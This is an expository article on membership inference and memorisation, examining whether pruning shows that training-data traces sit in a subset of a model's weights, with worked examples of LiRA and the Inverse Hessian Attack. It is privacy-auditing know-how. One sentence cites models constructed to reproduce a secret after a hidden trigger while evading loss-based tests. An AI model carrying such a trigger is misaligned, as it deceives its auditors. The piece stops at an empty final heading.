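# Parameter pruning and whether memorisation concentrates in a subset of a model's parameters

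## Membership inference, memorisation and what "a subset of parameters" can mean

A machine-learning model is a function that depends on many numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the function fits a collection of examples. Membership inference is the task of deciding, from the finished model, whether a given record was among those examples (a member) or not (a non-member). Sometimes membership is itself sensitive. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on the records of patients with HIV or cancer, where membership reveals a diagnosis. More often, auditors use membership inference as a general measure of how much a model reveals about its training data.

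An auditor with access to a model's parameters can run tests that an outsider cannot, but some of these tests need a lot of computing resources. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) proposes the Inverse Hessian Attack, which requires the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the model's error. This matrix has one entry for every pair of parameters. One network in the paper's experiments had 600 inputs, 32 hidden neurons and 100 outputs, which makes about 22,000 weights and a Hessian of about 500 million entries. For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian would have a billion billion entries.

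Suri and colleagues therefore suggested that an auditor might work with only some of the parameters. The Hessian grows with the square of the number of parameters, so using a tenth of them would reduce the matrix to a hundredth of its size. They linked the idea to pruning, which deletes weights that a network can do without, and called pruning's effect on membership knowledge "non-trivial" to understand. But pruning research mostly tests whether a smaller network stays accurate. A network could stay accurate with a tenth of its weights while the traces of individual records were in the other nine tenths, or spread across all the weights.

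### Loss, gradients and a first membership test

Training reduces a loss, a number that is large when the model's output on an example is bad. For a classifier, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 and a probability of 0.20 gives 1.61. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient.

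Suppose a model has a single weight w, predicts wx, and is trained with squared error. If w is 2 and a training record has x = 1 and a target of 3, the loss is 1 and the gradient is −2. A gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves w to 2.2 and lowers the loss on that record to 0.64. A membership tester looks for traces of such updates among those caused by all the other records. With black-box access, the tester sees only the model's outputs and can compute the loss if the correct label is known. White-box access adds the parameters, gradients and internal activations.

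The simplest test goes back to *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017). It uses only the loss, classifying a record as a member of the training set if its loss is below some threshold. Here it is applied to six invented records.

| Record | In the training set? | Probability of correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| B | yes | 0.95 | 0.05 |
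| C | yes | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| D | no | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| E | no | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| F | no | 0.20 | 1.61 |

With the threshold at 0.1, the test flags A, B and D. It correctly flags two of the three members, a true positive rate of 67%, and wrongly flags one of the three non-members, a false positive rate of 33%. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 removes the false positive but leaves only A flagged. Comparing every member with every non-member evaluates the test without fixing a threshold. The member has the lower loss in six of the nine pairs, so the AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random member above a random non-member, is 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

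An AUC averages over all thresholds, including those that label half of the non-members as members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued that this hides what matters for privacy. They imagined a test that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses on everyone else, which is a serious breach for those few people but has an AUC of about 0.51. On a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the loss threshold was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable at identifying members. Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

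Even at a low false positive rate, most of the candidates a test flags can be non-members if members are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are members, and a test finds 5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags five members and about ten non-members, so about two in three flags are wrong.

### Reference models and LiRA

The loss threshold fails on records C and D because it treats all records as equally hard. Any decent model gets D right, but C is hard enough that a probability of 0.60 may already suggest that it was in the training data. To tell the two cases apart, a tester can train reference models (or shadow models) of the same kind as the target on random samples of similar data, with the record in question included in about half of the samples.

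Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, uses these models to test whether the target model trained on the record. The tester takes the probability p that each reference model gives to the record's correct label and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), because the converted values roughly follow a bell curve. The tester then fits one curve to the values from models that trained on the record and another to the values from models that did not. Finally, the tester converts the target model's probability in the same way and divides the first curve's height at that value by the second's.

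Suppose that reference models typically give record C a probability of 0.60 if they trained on it and 0.10 if they did not, and that both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The target's 0.60 is then about 30 times more likely if C is a member than if it is not. If the typical values for record D are 0.98 and 0.97, the target's 0.97 gives a ratio of 0.92, which is almost no evidence either way. LiRA therefore ranks C above D, whereas the loss threshold ranked D above C. An offline version needs less compute because it trains only models that lack the record, then measures how unusual the target's confidence would be for a non-member.

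On CIFAR-10, LiRA with 256 reference models found 8.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the loss threshold found almost none. Their accuracies were much closer, at 63.8% for LiRA and 59.4% for the threshold. AUC can even rank tests in the wrong order. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) repeated the comparison in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. A single global threshold had a higher AUC than offline LiRA (0.60 against 0.56), but at a false positive rate of 0.1% it found 0.1% of members, against 3.3% for LiRA.

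How much a membership inference attack can find depends heavily on how the developer trained the model. In the same experiments, stronger measures against overfitting cut the share of members that the full version of LiRA found from 10.3% to 2.7%, and starting from a pretrained network cut it to 0.5%. Both changes raised test accuracy. Attacks on language models also seem to have limited success. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters and found that LiRA stayed below an AUC of 0.7 under typical training conditions. A test on part of a model therefore needs a baseline from the whole of the same model, because a poor result for the part may only mean that the model leaks little anywhere.

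### Four measures of memorisation

Researchers who look for memorisation inside a network have to decide what counts as memorisation, and the experiments use different measures.

The most exact one compares models trained with and without an example. Vitaly Feldman proposed it in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), and Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, put it to work on real networks. The score of example i is

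mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i),

where the probabilities run over the randomness of training. If networks classify a photograph correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 15% of the time otherwise, its score is 0.80. Computing this one example at a time would take millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained a few thousand networks on random 70% subsets and, for each example, compared the networks that happened to include it with those that did not. About 32% of the examples in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, scored 0.3 or more. The high scorers were a mixture of unusual but valid images and outliers or mislabelled ones.

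A method that needs less compute is to give some training images deliberately wrong labels. Nothing in the other images predicts a wrong label, so a network that outputs it must have memorised it. A single training run is then enough to identify a set of memorised examples with certainty. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) note in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that studies of where memorisation sits in a network commonly use such labels. These examples are somewhat artificial, however. A cat labelled as a lorry conflicts with everything else the network learns, while general cat features can help the network classify an odd-looking cat with its proper label, so the two may not be stored in the same weights.

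For generative models the usual measure is verbatim reproduction. A tester prompts a language model with the beginning of a training text and checks whether it continues the text exactly. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) distinguishes this discoverable memorisation from extractable memorisation, where the tester may use any prompt to elicit the text. The fourth measure is the success of membership inference, which can reflect even slight detectable differences in behaviour.

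The leave-one-out score and LiRA use nearly the same experiment, comparing models that saw a record with models that did not. They differ because the leave-one-out score depends only on whether the answers are right or wrong. If training on an image raises the probability of its correct label from 0.97 to 0.999, the network is right either way and the score is near zero. On LiRA's scale, the same change moves the value from 3.5 to 6.9, which can be easy to detect.

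Near-duplicates cause another problem for the leave-one-out score. When the training set contains two almost identical images, removing one changes little because the network can still learn the answer from the other. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) points out that both images therefore score low even if the network has memorised both. The researchers attached an extra output layer to a network and trained it to predict an arbitrary label for each image from the network's internal features. The layer's performance on an image hardly correlated with that image's leave-one-out score (r = 0.08). They attribute this to the two methods measuring different things. The leave-one-out score mostly measures whether the rest of the data would have been enough to get the image right, while fitting an arbitrary label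 measures whether the features distinguish the image from others at all.

The sharpest difference is between detecting that a text was in the training set and getting the model to reproduce it. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest for one of Hayes and colleagues' models, 713 were members of the training set, yet the easiest of those to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) likewise reports a membership score of 0.97 alongside an extraction rate of zero. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) shows that the reverse can also happen, with models constructed to reproduce a secret in full after a special trigger even though tests based on the loss of the secret text find no sign of it. So if a model stops reciting a passage after some of its neurons are deleted, the passage's membership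 in the training set may still be detectable.

Memorisation also depends on the rest of the training set. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, removed the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images most exposed to LiRA and retrained. The true positive rate on the remaining images was 0.6% at a false positive rate of 0.01%, compared with the 0.1% they expected, because images that had been safe became the new outliers. Findings about which weights hold which records therefore apply only to the trained model that was studied.

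### Sufficient, necessary and separable subsets

The claim that memorisation is in a subset of a model's parameters can mean three things. The subset is sufficient if a tester can infer from it whether an example was in the training data about as well as from the whole model. It is necessary if removing it destroys the memorisation, and separable if removing it also leaves the model's other abilities intact.

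Suppose a network has memorised one mislabelled photograph in two neurons. Each neuron responds only to that photograph, and either one alone pushes the output to the wrong label. The weights of the first neuron are a sufficient subset, because a tester who finds a detector for that photograph knows that it was in the training set. They are not a necessary subset, because setting them to zero leaves the second neuron still producing the label. The two neurons together are necessary, and since they do nothing else they are also separable. Necessity alone does not show that a subset is specific to memorisation, since removing the first layer of almost any network destroys the memorisation along with everything else.

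The auditor's shortcut requires only a sufficient subset, which doesn't have to be necessary or separable. Many experiments on where memorisation sits delete parts of a network and observe what it can no longer do, so they test necessity and separability. Even if memorisation survives a deletion, the deleted part may have held a readable copy. Sufficiency also depends on the test and the metric, since a subset that matches the full model's AUC may lose most of the full model's true positives at a low false positive rate.

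How the auditor leaves parameters out also matters. The auditor can run the whole network as usual and keep only some entries of the gradient or Hessian. The loss then still depends on every weight, and the auditor can still use any information in it. Pruning the network and testing what is left is a different experiment, because it also changes the outputs.

The subset can consist of single weights, neurons or whole layers. Feldman and Zhang found early evidence about layers. To save computation, they trained a network once on all the data, froze everything but the last layer, and retrained only that layer on random subsets of the data. The resulting estimates failed completely to detect memorised examples, so they concluded that most memorisation happens in the earlier layers. The frozen layers had already trained on every example, so leaving one out of the last layer's training changed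 little.

A subset can also consist of directions in weight space, which are combinations of weights. Suppose a model's general ability depends on the sum of two weights and a memorised record depends on their difference, and that the weights are 5 and 3. Deleting either weight damages the general ability. Setting both to 4 keeps the sum at 8 and brings the difference to zero, which removes the memorised record and preserves the ability, even though neither weight held the memorisation alone. An auditor may have to read every parameter in the model to compute a direction, but a test confined to 100 directions needs a Hessian of only 100 by 100.

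## Pruning experiments: how few weights a network needs to stay accurate

Pruning is the main reason to think an auditor could leave out most of a model's weights. The basic procedure has changed little since Le Cun, Denker and Solla described it in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990). Researchers train a network, score every weight for importance, delete the lowest-scoring weights by fixing them at zero, train the remaining ones further, and repeat. The further training, called fine-tuning, starts from the trained values of the remaining weights and recovers some of the lost accuracy.

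Le Cun and colleagues pruned a small network of 2,578 weights, trained on about 9,300 examples to read handwritten digits. They deleted about 60% of the weights with almost no change in training or test error. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, pruned much larger networks trained on ImageNet photographs. They cut AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million and VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million without losing accuracy.

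Both groups deleted individual weights, which is called unstructured pruning. This leaves zeros scattered through the network, which makes it little faster on ordinary hardware. Structured pruning deletes whole channels, neurons or attention heads, leaving an ordinary smaller network.

### Importance scores

The simplest score is a weight's magnitude, its distance from zero. A better one estimates how much the loss would rise without the weight. Deleting a weight w changes it by −w, and for small changes the loss then changes by about

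−g·w + ½·h·w²,

where g is the gradient for that weight and h is the curvature, the weight's own entry on the diagonal of the Hessian. At the end of training the gradient on the training data is close to zero, so Le Cun and colleagues dropped the first term and used ½·h·w² as the score.

This score can rank weights differently from magnitude. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 scores 0.5, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.2 scores 0.1. Magnitude pruning deletes the first weight because it is smaller, so the loss rises by about 0.5 instead of 0.1. In the digit network, deleting weights by the curvature score raised the training error much less than deleting them by magnitude. Random deletion raised it too much for its curve to fit on the same graph.

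The curvature score treats each weight separately, which fails when the effect of deleting one weight depends on the others. Suppose a model's output is the sum of two weights, both equal to 1, the correct output is 2, and the loss is the squared error. Each weight has a curvature of 2 and a score of 1, so the predicted loss from deleting both is 2, but the real loss is 4. In the digit network, the predictions were accurate for about the first 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the weights, and then were too low. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1993) addresses this by using the rest of the Hessian as well, which brings back the computation that the auditor wanted to avoid.

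A faster alternative keeps only the first term, gradient times weight. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) derives such a score, which takes little extra computation because training already computes the gradients. On a fully trained network's training data, however, the gradients are near zero, so the score is not very informative. According to *MoreauPruner* (2024), the method still works for language models because researchers score the weights on calibration data, a sample of text from outside the training set, where the gradients are not zero. If both weights in the example above had a gradient of 1 on that text, they would score 0.1 and 1, and the method would delete the weight that the curvature score protects. Which weights count as important therefore depends on the score and on the data used to compute it.

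### Lottery tickets

Fine-tuning makes it hard to tell where a pruned network's ability comes from, because the surviving weights are trained further. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) tested the positions of the surviving weights separately from their trained values. They trained a randomly initialised network, deleted the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their initial values, and trained the resulting sparse network. They repeated this cycle to get smaller and smaller networks, usually deleting 20% of the remaining weights each time. They called a sparse network a winning ticket if it matched the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps than the full network needed.

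Frankle and Carbin started with a network of 266,000 weights for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Pruned versions trained from their original initial values, called winning tickets, matched its accuracy with only 3.6% of the weights and beat it by about 0.3 percentage points with 13.5%. As a control, they gave the surviving weights new random initial values. These networks fell below the original's accuracy when about 21% of the weights were left. On CIFAR-10, the best tickets from three small convolutional networks beat the originals by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points.

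Winning tickets were harder to find in larger networks. At the usual learning rate, Frankle and Carbin found none in VGG-19 or in a 20-layer residual network, and had to lower the rate or raise it gradually at the start of training. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) then tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Sparse networks reset to their initial weights reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network and hardly better than sparse networks with randomly chosen weights. When they instead rewound the weights to their values about 5% of the way through training, the sparse networks matched the full network's accuracy.

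The reset erases the final values of a winning ticket's weights, so the ticket keeps only the mask from the first round of training, the list of which weights survive. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, argued that the mask itself can carry a lot of information about the training data. There are about 2 to the power of 286,000 ways to keep 50,000 weights out of a million, so a mask could hold up to 286,000 bits. In their experiments, sparse networks with masks taken from trained networks could memorise more noisy examples than equally sparse networks with masks chosen before training. The experiments measured how much a network could go on to memorise, but did not test whether the mask reveals which examples were in the training set.

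### Training the small network from scratch

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, used a simpler control. They took the small network that a pruning method had produced, replaced its weights with new random values, and trained it again. Because a small network needs less computation per pass over the data, they also tried training it for longer, using up to roughly as much computation as training the large network had taken. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the longer training in the last column.

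| Network and data | What the method removed | Full network | Pruned and fine-tuned | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | filters | 93.63 | 93.41 | 93.78 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 50% of channels | 72.63 | 72.32 | 73.08 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | filters | 73.31 | 72.56 | 73.03 |
| PreResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 95% of single weights | 95.04 | 92.35 | 91.55 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60% of single weights | 76.15 | 76.09 | 74.91 |

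In structured pruning, keeping the trained values of the surviving weights gave no advantage, but the network's shape sometimes did. VGG networks with channel counts chosen by one pruning method needed only a fifth as many parameters as uniformly pruned ones to reach the same accuracy, although in some more modern networks the two methods did equally well. In unstructured pruning on ImageNet, however, networks that kept their trained values mostly did noticeably better.

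Liu and colleagues also repeated the lottery ticket experiment. A ResNet-50 with 80% of its weights deleted, trained at a low learning rate, reached 90.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from its original initial values and 89.7% from new random ones. At the usual, higher rate, both versions did better and the gap almost vanished, at 91.8% and 91.7%. Frankle and Carbin accepted this result for VGG-19 with up to 80% of its weights removed, but found that initial values mattered again when they removed more, up to 98.5%.

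Whether pruning beats training from scratch remains disputed. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) lists newer methods that beat training from scratch, and *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) attributes much of the confusion to poorly chosen training settings and to how easily a pruned network trains. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020), Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues compared 81 papers and found so few shared benchmarks that it was hard to rank the methods.

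This matters for the auditor, who wants to read the trained values of a few weights, because Suri and colleagues cited Liu and colleagues when they linked their shortcut to pruning. A pruned network can be accurate because its structure suits the task and it has just had more training, whatever values its surviving weights held before. High accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that those weights carried the ability, and even weaker evidence that they carried traces of individual records.

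### Large language models

Retraining a large language model is expensive, so researchers often prune one without retraining it, as in SparseGPT (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023). The model then has to stay accurate using only the remaining weights, with little or no further training, so these experiments are closer to the auditor's situation than those on image classifiers.

Language modelling is a harder test of pruning than classification, and the sparsities that classifiers tolerate do not carry over easily. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) points out that a tenfold saving in memory or time needs a sparsity of at least 90%. The paper tested structured pruning methods at sparsities from 50% to 99%. At the high end most methods failed, either crashing or leaving a model with infinite perplexity, meaning it gave some of the actual text a probability of zero. The paper's own method held up better,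 but it also failed on the smaller Qwen3 models at 99%.

Work on the scores continues. *CoCurve* (2026) uses curvature to choose which whole structures to prune across a model's modules, *QK-Wanda* (2026) prunes single weights while treating the query and key parts of an attention layer together, and *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) aims at extreme sparsity. Computation and memory are still a problem, since even first-order scores need gradients for the whole model. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) tries to reduce both.

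Even if pruning left only 1% of a billion weights, the exact Hessian would still have 100 trillion entries, too many to be practical.

### From accuracy to membership

Test accuracy alone can't show whether pruning makes it easier or harder to tell which images a network was trained on. Test sets contain only non-members, images the network was not trained on, while membership shows in the difference between members and non-members. Suppose a network is right on 96% of its training images and 92% of new ones, and three pruned versions all keep the 92%. If the first is right on 92% of the training images, the gap is gone, and a tester who guesses "member" whenever the network is right does no better than chance. If the second is right on 96%, the gap is still four points, and if the third is right on 100%, it has doubled to eight.

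In some pruning experiments the gap between training and test error shrinks, and in others it grows. Le Cun and colleagues reported an early case of it shrinking. They halved the size of a digit network with 10,000 parameters by removing its second-to-last layer. The training error rose tenfold but the test error rose only 50%, and the network misclassified a smaller share of test digits than before. The layer had mostly helped the network fit its training examples more closely.

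Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, pruned a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 by repeatedly deleting small weights and retraining. At the sparsity with the best validation accuracy, the pruned network had lower training loss than the full network, especially on the examples with the most influence on training. With 99.08% of the weights removed, it was still more accurate than the full network on test images, but its training loss was higher, again mainly on the influential examples.

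They also tested memorisation by giving some training images random wrong labels. In the full VGG-16, the average loss on these images was 0.03 to 0.13 higher than on correctly labelled ones, depending on how many images were mislabelled. In the network pruned to the best sparsity, the gap was 1.38 to 2.97. The pruned network memorised much less than the full one and classified new images better.

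Pruning can also widen the gap between training and test accuracy. He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Double Descent*, pruned networks trained with 20% to 80% wrong labels. At moderate sparsities, test accuracy fell while training accuracy held steady. The networks stopped fitting the wrong labels and improved on new images only at higher sparsities. The same pattern appeared even with random pruning. *Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably* (2023) proves the extreme case for a two-layer network: after heavy random pruning, training can still drive the training loss towards zero by memorising noise, while the network does no better than guessing on new data.

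Training accuracy can also fail to show the change. Frankle and Carbin's small tickets classified 100% of the training images correctly with as little as 2% of the weights, and their test accuracy rose, so the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed. LiRA uses the model's confidence, so it could still detect differences that these accuracies miss.

All of these experiments train the network on the members again after removing weights. Jin and colleagues showed how much this can matter by putting VGG-16 through the same retraining schedule without deleting any weights. Its test accuracy was indistinguishable from that of the pruned networks until they had less than about 1% of their weights left. If a pruned and fine-tuned network leaks membership, the leak may therefore come from the fine-tuning rather than from information already in the surviving weights.

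A more direct reason for an auditor to be wary of pruning scores is that the curvature score estimates the rise in average loss over the whole training set. Suppose a network has 50,000 training images, and deleting one weight raises the loss on a single memorised image by 5 and changes nothing else. The average rises by 0.0001. A weight whose deletion raises the loss on every image by 0.001 scores ten times higher. Pruning would delete the first weight long before the second, although the first is far more informative about who was in the training set. Using calibration data makes this worse, because a weight that matters only for one training passage may have no effect on text from outside the training set.

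This argument does not apply to magnitude scores, which are calculated without the data, and it assumes that some weights matter only to single records. If traces of each record are spread over all the weights, there is no particular reason for a pruning score to rank them low. *Pruning as a Defense* (2025) found that pruning reduces memorisation in language models, but this is consistent with both possibilities, since removing weights could delete record-specific ones or degrade traces spread across the network. An auditor who keeps the top-scoring tenth of the weights should therefore compare it with a random tenth, which is not biased against weights that matter only to individual records.

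## Theory: what parameters reveal about membership and what a subset loses

Reading a model's weights, whether all of them or a subset, helps an auditor only if they reveal something about membership that the outputs do not. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, proved that a membership test needs only the loss if the trained weights follow a particular probability distribution. Suri and colleagues replied that ordinary training does not produce this distribution, and derived the Inverse Hessian Attack from a different one.

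### When the loss is enough

Training involves chance, for example in the order in which the network sees the examples, so the same data can produce many different sets of weights. The best possible membership test works out how likely the observed weights are if the record was in the training set, and divides that by how likely they are if it was not. This holds for any training method. To calculate the ratio, Sablayrolles and colleagues assumed that the probability of ending up with weights θ is proportional to

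exp(−(total loss of θ on the training records) / T).

This is the Boltzmann distribution from physics. It makes models with a lower training loss more likely, and the temperature T sets how much more likely.

In the ratio, the losses on all the other training records appear both above and below the line and cancel. The logarithm of what remains is

(τ − ℓ) / T,

where ℓ is the model's loss on the record and τ is a threshold for that record, calculated from the losses of models that trained on the other records but not on this one. The model's weights enter only through ℓ, so a tester who knows the loss gains nothing from seeing them.

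With T = 1 and the usual classification loss, the ratio is the probability the model gives the correct label, divided by the average probability from models that never saw the record. For Record C from the earlier example, the model gave 0.60 and models that had not trained on it gave 0.10. The ratio is 6, so if the probability of membership was 50% beforehand, it is now 86%. For Record D, both values were 0.97, so the ratio is 1 and the tester learns nothing about whether the record was a member.

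The threshold τ is too hard to calculate exactly, so Sablayrolles and colleagues approximated it. Using one value of τ for every record gives a loss threshold. Estimating τ separately for each record requires reference models, as in LiRA. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the single threshold was right about membership 77.1% of the time and the separate thresholds 77.6%.

They also tried a test that compares the model's weights with those of a model trained on separate data and checks whether the difference lies in the direction that training on the record would move the weights. On a simple classifier of lorries and boats with 400 images, this test was right 57.0% of the time, against 54.4% for the single loss threshold. With 6,000 images, the figures were 51.8% and 51.0%. The test's higher accuracy does not contradict the theorem, because a single threshold only crudely approximates τ. The test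 does not carry over to neural networks, because two networks can compute the same function with their channels in a different order, which makes a weight-by-weight comparison meaningless.

Jebreel and colleagues cited the theorem in 2026 as a reason to study only black-box attacks. If the theorem applied to ordinary networks, the auditor's shortcut would be pointless, because computing the loss takes one pass through the network and no Hessian.

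### Why ordinary training breaks the argument

The Boltzmann distribution applies to a training method that adds scaled random noise to every step and shrinks the steps towards zero. In ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the noise comes from estimating the gradient on a small random batch of records, and the step size stays fixed or at least well above zero. Suri and colleagues used newer results on stochastic gradient descent to work out which weights it tends to produce.

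The two distributions differ in how far the weights spread around the point of lowest loss. Under the Boltzmann distribution, they spread far in directions where the loss is flat and little where it is steep. In ordinary training, the batch noise is larger in steep directions, which roughly cancels this effect. When the learning rate is small and there is no weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the formula that Suri and colleagues derived gives about the same spread in every direction.

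This changes which movements of the weights are good evidence of membership. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 100 in one weight and 1 in another, and a record has a gradient of 1 in both. Training on the record shifts the point of lowest loss in proportion to gradient divided by curvature, so by 0.01 in the steep weight and 1 in the other, in some unit. Under the Boltzmann distribution, the weights vary by about 0.1 and 1 in the same unit, so the shift in the steep weight is a tenth of its noise. If both weights vary by 1, that shift is a hundredth of the noise. The evidence in the steep weight is then ten times weaker than under the Boltzmann distribution, and a good test should rely on it less.

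This adjustment cannot be made from the loss alone. A small movement of the weights changes the loss on a record by the movement times the record's gradient g. That product is the right way to combine the evidence under the Boltzmann distribution, but in ordinary training the right combination is the movement times H⁻¹g, where H is the Hessian. Computing this requires access to the weights.

### The Inverse Hessian Attack term by term

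The attack gives a record the score

ℓ/(1 + μ) − (I₁ + I₂ + I₃ + I₄)/λ,

where λ is the learning rate and μ is the momentum, the share of each training step that carries over into the next. A higher score means that the record is more likely to be a member. Leaving out factors that are almost exactly 1, the two main terms are

I₁ = ‖H⁻¹g‖² / n and I₂ = 2 (H⁻¹G) · (H⁻¹g),

where n is the number of training records and G is the gradient of the loss on all the other records, added up and divided by n.

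The vector H⁻¹g, divided by n, estimates how far the point of lowest loss would move if the record were removed from the training set. I₁ measures the size of that movement. H⁻¹G estimates how far the model's actual weights are from the point of lowest loss on the other records alone. I₂ measures whether this displacement lines up with the direction in which the record pulls the weights.

For a non-member, the displacement is only noise, so I₂ averages zero and I₁ + I₂ averages I₁. For a member, the displacement includes the record's own contribution, so I₂ averages −2I₁ and the sum averages −I₁. The score reverses the sign, so members average I₁/λ and non-members −I₁/λ. I₁ therefore puts each record's dividing line halfway between the two averages. LiRA needs reference models to do this.

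The loss ℓ has a plus sign in the score, which seems wrong because members tend to have lower losses. Suri and colleagues argue, in a derivation they describe as not fully rigorous, that the other terms outweigh it and the score falls as the loss rises. The terms I₃ and I₄ come from weight decay, which was very weak in their experiments.

They tested the terms separately on a smaller version of Purchase-100, a collection of shopping records that the network sorts into 100 categories.

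| Terms used | AUC | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| I₁ | 0.591 | 0.09% |
| I₂ | 0.704 | 0.70% |
| I₁ and I₂ | 0.779 | 16.65% |
| Loss, I₁ and I₂ | 0.791 | 19.00% |
| All | 0.791 | 19.09% |

I₂ contains most of the membership signal, but without I₁ to set the threshold, it can be used to identify very few members at a low false positive rate. I₃ and I₄ add almost nothing.

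The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped near the final weights, that training has reached a steady state, and that each record's loss is close to the average. It also assumes that removing one record changes neither the Hessian nor the lowest achievable loss, which Suri and colleagues expect to hold unless the record is an outlier. But networks memorise outliers most, so the theory is least reliable for the records auditors care about most.

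### Results against LiRA

Suri and colleagues compared the attack with LiRA, using 127 reference models, on three very small models. The Purchase-100 model had about 22,500 parameters, and the model for FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, had about 4,800. For MNIST-Odd, the task of classifying handwritten digits as odd or even, they used logistic regression, which has a single layer of weights.

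| Data | AUC, loss threshold | AUC, LiRA | AUC, Inverse Hessian Attack | Members found at 0.1% false positives, LiRA | Members found at 0.1% false positives, Inverse Hessian Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 0.531 | 0.644 | 0.703 | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| MNIST-Odd | 0.500 | 0.568 | 0.542 | 0.63% | 0.51% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.507 | 0.578 | 0.594 | 0.63% | 0.89% |

The attack won clearly on Purchase-100 and narrowly on FashionMNIST, but lost on MNIST-Odd, where the theory should have fitted best because the loss function is quadratic by design.

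Suri and colleagues also tested the self-influence score, g · H⁻¹g, which Gilad Cohen and Raja Giryes had proposed as a sign of membership. It estimates how much the loss on a record would rise if the record were removed from the training set. Its AUC was the same as that of the loss threshold on all three data sets. The score uses the inverse Hessian but leaves out G, so it does not account for where the model's weights ended up. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) found in *ImpMIA* that an adapted self-influence attack matched LiRA's AUC of 0.80 on a much larger network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, however, it identified only 0.05% of members, against 0.55% for LiRA, even though LiRA's reference models had the wrong training settings.

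The Inverse Hessian Attack needs all the other training records, because G is calculated from them. With only 90% of them, its AUC on the smaller Purchase-100 data fell from 0.791 to 0.733, and the share of members it found at a 0.1% false positive rate fell from 19.1% to 4.2%. With 20% of them, the AUC was 0.577. A developer or a regulator with access to the data can meet this requirement, but an outsider usually can't.

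The attack's advantage might come more from this extra knowledge than from access to the weights. To check, Suri and colleagues gave a black-box test the same knowledge by training 100 reference models for each record on all the other records. The test reached an AUC of 0.737, against 0.791 for their attack. But ordinary LiRA reached 0.767 with less information, so the black-box test was probably far from optimal. Suri and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the gap between the best white-box and the best black-box tests is unknown.

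Better evidence that the weights add information is that LiRA and the Inverse Hessian Attack often flagged different members. At a false positive rate of 30%, LiRA flagged 65% of 500 members and the Inverse Hessian Attack flagged 64%, but their results matched for only 44% of the 500. Two independent tests with these detection rates would match for about 54%, so the attack was detecting members that LiRA tended to miss.

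The attack did worse on a deeper network. With four layers instead of two, its AUC on the smaller Purchase-100 data was 0.691, against 0.843 for LiRA. Some directions in weight space have almost no curvature, so the attack adds a small damping constant to the curvature in every direction to avoid dividing by a number near zero. The size of this constant was part of the problem, since raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 lifted the AUC to 0.768. Choosing the constant before an audit is an unsolved problem.

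### The cost of the Hessian

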